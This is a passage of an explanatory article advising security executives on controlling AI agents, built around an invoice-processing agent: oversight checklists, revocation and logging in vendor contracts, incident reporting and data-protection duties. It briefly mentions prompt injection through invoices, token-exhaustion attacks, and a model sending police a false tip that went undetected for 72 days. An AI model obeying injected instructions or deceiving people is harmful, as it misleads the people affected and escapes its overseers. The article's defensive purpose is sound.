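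The NCSC is still developing formal guidance to replace this advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A CISO who bases a policy on the August text should therefore plan to revise that policy.

OpenAI has a checklist for CISOs with seven items:

- keep an inventory of agents and their owners
- rank agents by the harm they could do
- set conditions for expanding their reach
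- limit their authority to the task
- test safeguards under realistic conditions
- review agents again after meaningful changes
- prepare to intervene.

The agencies would accept most of these items, but they and OpenAI disagree about what a company may do once its controls work. OpenAI suggests that teams consider giving agents more capabilities as evidence builds up, and its example includes payments. The agencies also recommend expanding access in stages, but their advice on low-risk tasks still applies at the last stage. OpenAI earns more when companies use agents more widely. The agencies have no such interest, but they also don't pay for processing invoices by hand.

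For the invoice agent, a sensible default is to follow the agencies and have a clerk release each payment. Even this goes somewhat beyond their advice, because the agent would still read sensitive bank details. If the company later lets the agent pay matched invoices without a clerk's approval, the finance director should record that this departs from official guidance and explain why the tested limits justify it. Otherwise, a pilot can become normal practice without anyone having decided that it should.

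US agencies published another document in October, after the summer's incidents at AI developers. In it, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency list ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. An executive at the security vendor Mitiga objects that the document's definition of an incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection (TechRadar, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*). If he is right, an ordinary company's incident plan needs a broader definition, because an invoice containing injected instructions is one of the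 most likely causes of its agent going wrong.

### How security executives balance control and usefulness

Most public statements by security executives are opinions about what others should do. For example, Sam Curry, Zscaler's CISO, suggests a separate network zone for a sales department's agents but offers no results from trying it.

Harshil Parikh, a vice president at the software security vendor Checkmarx, compares deploying an agent to "onboarding a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission". In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, he says that somebody must be able to stop the agent without a meeting. He also says his company has for some time been building agents with controls such as sandboxing and expiring credentials, and that operating an agent with oversight is much harder than getting it to work in a laboratory. His account is closer to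 practice, though he gives no figures for the effort or results.

Jason Grad's handling of OpenClaw at Massive is better evidence of what a company actually did, although he is a chief executive, not a CISO. Banning the agent first and testing it in isolation later let his staff learn about it without risking customer data. But Massive is a small company and had a commercial reason to experiment. A bank with thousands of staff could take the same steps in the same order, but would need far more people to review requests and provide test machines.

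### What to require of vendors

A company has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. If it rents the invoice agent as a service, it could ask for these terms:

| Subject | What the contract should require | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | A record of each tool call, its authority and its result, exported within minutes | Trace one test payment from request to ledger |
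| Revocation | A way to disable one copy or all copies, with a time limit for each | Time a shutdown, then try the old credentials |
| Changes | Notice before the vendor changes the model, tools or data locations | Confirm that new actions stay off until the company approves them |
| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours of a suspected breach, even if the cause is unknown | Call the vendor's emergency contact during a drill |
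| Test evidence | Recent results, the settings used and the failures found | Compare the test with the company's own planned use |
| Components | A list of the software and outside services the agent relies on | Look for unapproved or outdated parts |

The numbers are suggestions for negotiation, and a small customer may not get them from a large provider. If it doesn't, the CISO can compensate by reducing the agent's access. For example, if the vendor won't export its logs, the company could let the agent prepare payments but not release them, since the company's own payment system records who released them.

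Slow disclosure is a risk. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar says that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. He also says that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, and that Google took about four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in stressing such delays.

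These delays affect how long a customer should keep its own logs. If the customer deletes them after 90 days, a warning on day 84 leaves six days to copy the evidence, and one after four months comes too late. Keeping records of actions and sign-ins for a year would be safer, but keeping the full text of prompts that long would not.

Vendors should also say who tested their product. CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security firms, has launched a standard for firms that test systems built on language models, according to Professional Security. An accredited firm has shown that it can do such tests, but accreditation doesn't show whether a particular product passed. OpenAI suggests asking third-party vendors for threat models and past security audits when adopting their services. The CISO should also ask what the audits covered, because an audit of the vendor's offices and servers may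 not have included the agent's tools.

The contract should cover service limits too. Providers often charge by the token (the fragment of text, not the credential). An attacker can exhaust a customer's quota with automated prompts or run up its bill with requests that make the model repeatedly process its own output. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that five national agencies advise organisations to learn how pricing and quotas work before signing. The agencies also suggest using several providers and, for critical infrastructure, keeping manual fallbacks. A spending alert could reveal an attack on the invoice agent, but a hard limit could also stop payments at the end of a busy month.

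### Legal duties

Most guidance on agents is voluntary, but existing law applies to what agents do. Supplier records include people's names and email addresses and, for sole traders, their bank details. In Britain, data protection law requires the company to keep this information secure and to have a written contract with any provider that processes it on the company's behalf.

If the agent leaks the records, the company normally has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The same rule applies whether an attacker or the agent's mistake caused the leak. Privacy staff should decide whether to notify, but they can decide in time only if engineers call them at the start of an investigation. If a vendor waits a week to warn its customer, the people affected are left exposed for that week, even if the customer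 then meets its own deadline.

The EU has delayed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so they do not yet apply. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that matches invoices is unlikely to. The Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to assign people to oversee them and to keep the systems' logs. A company building a recruitment agent now should include human oversight and logging, since adding them later could mean rebuilding the agent.

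NIST has also proposed control overlays for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses. Its August 2025 plan included separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. Private companies don't have to follow them unless a contract or regulator requires it. A company that already audits itself against NIST's catalogue should check for the latest versions of the overlays before writing its own controls.

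Legal staff should also consider what outsiders may reasonably believe about an agent's authority. If the invoice agent has been corresponding with the document-signing vendor for months, the vendor may treat the agent's renewal request as the company's own. The company can reduce this risk by telling the vendor in writing that the agent may discuss invoices but only a named manager can renew the contract.
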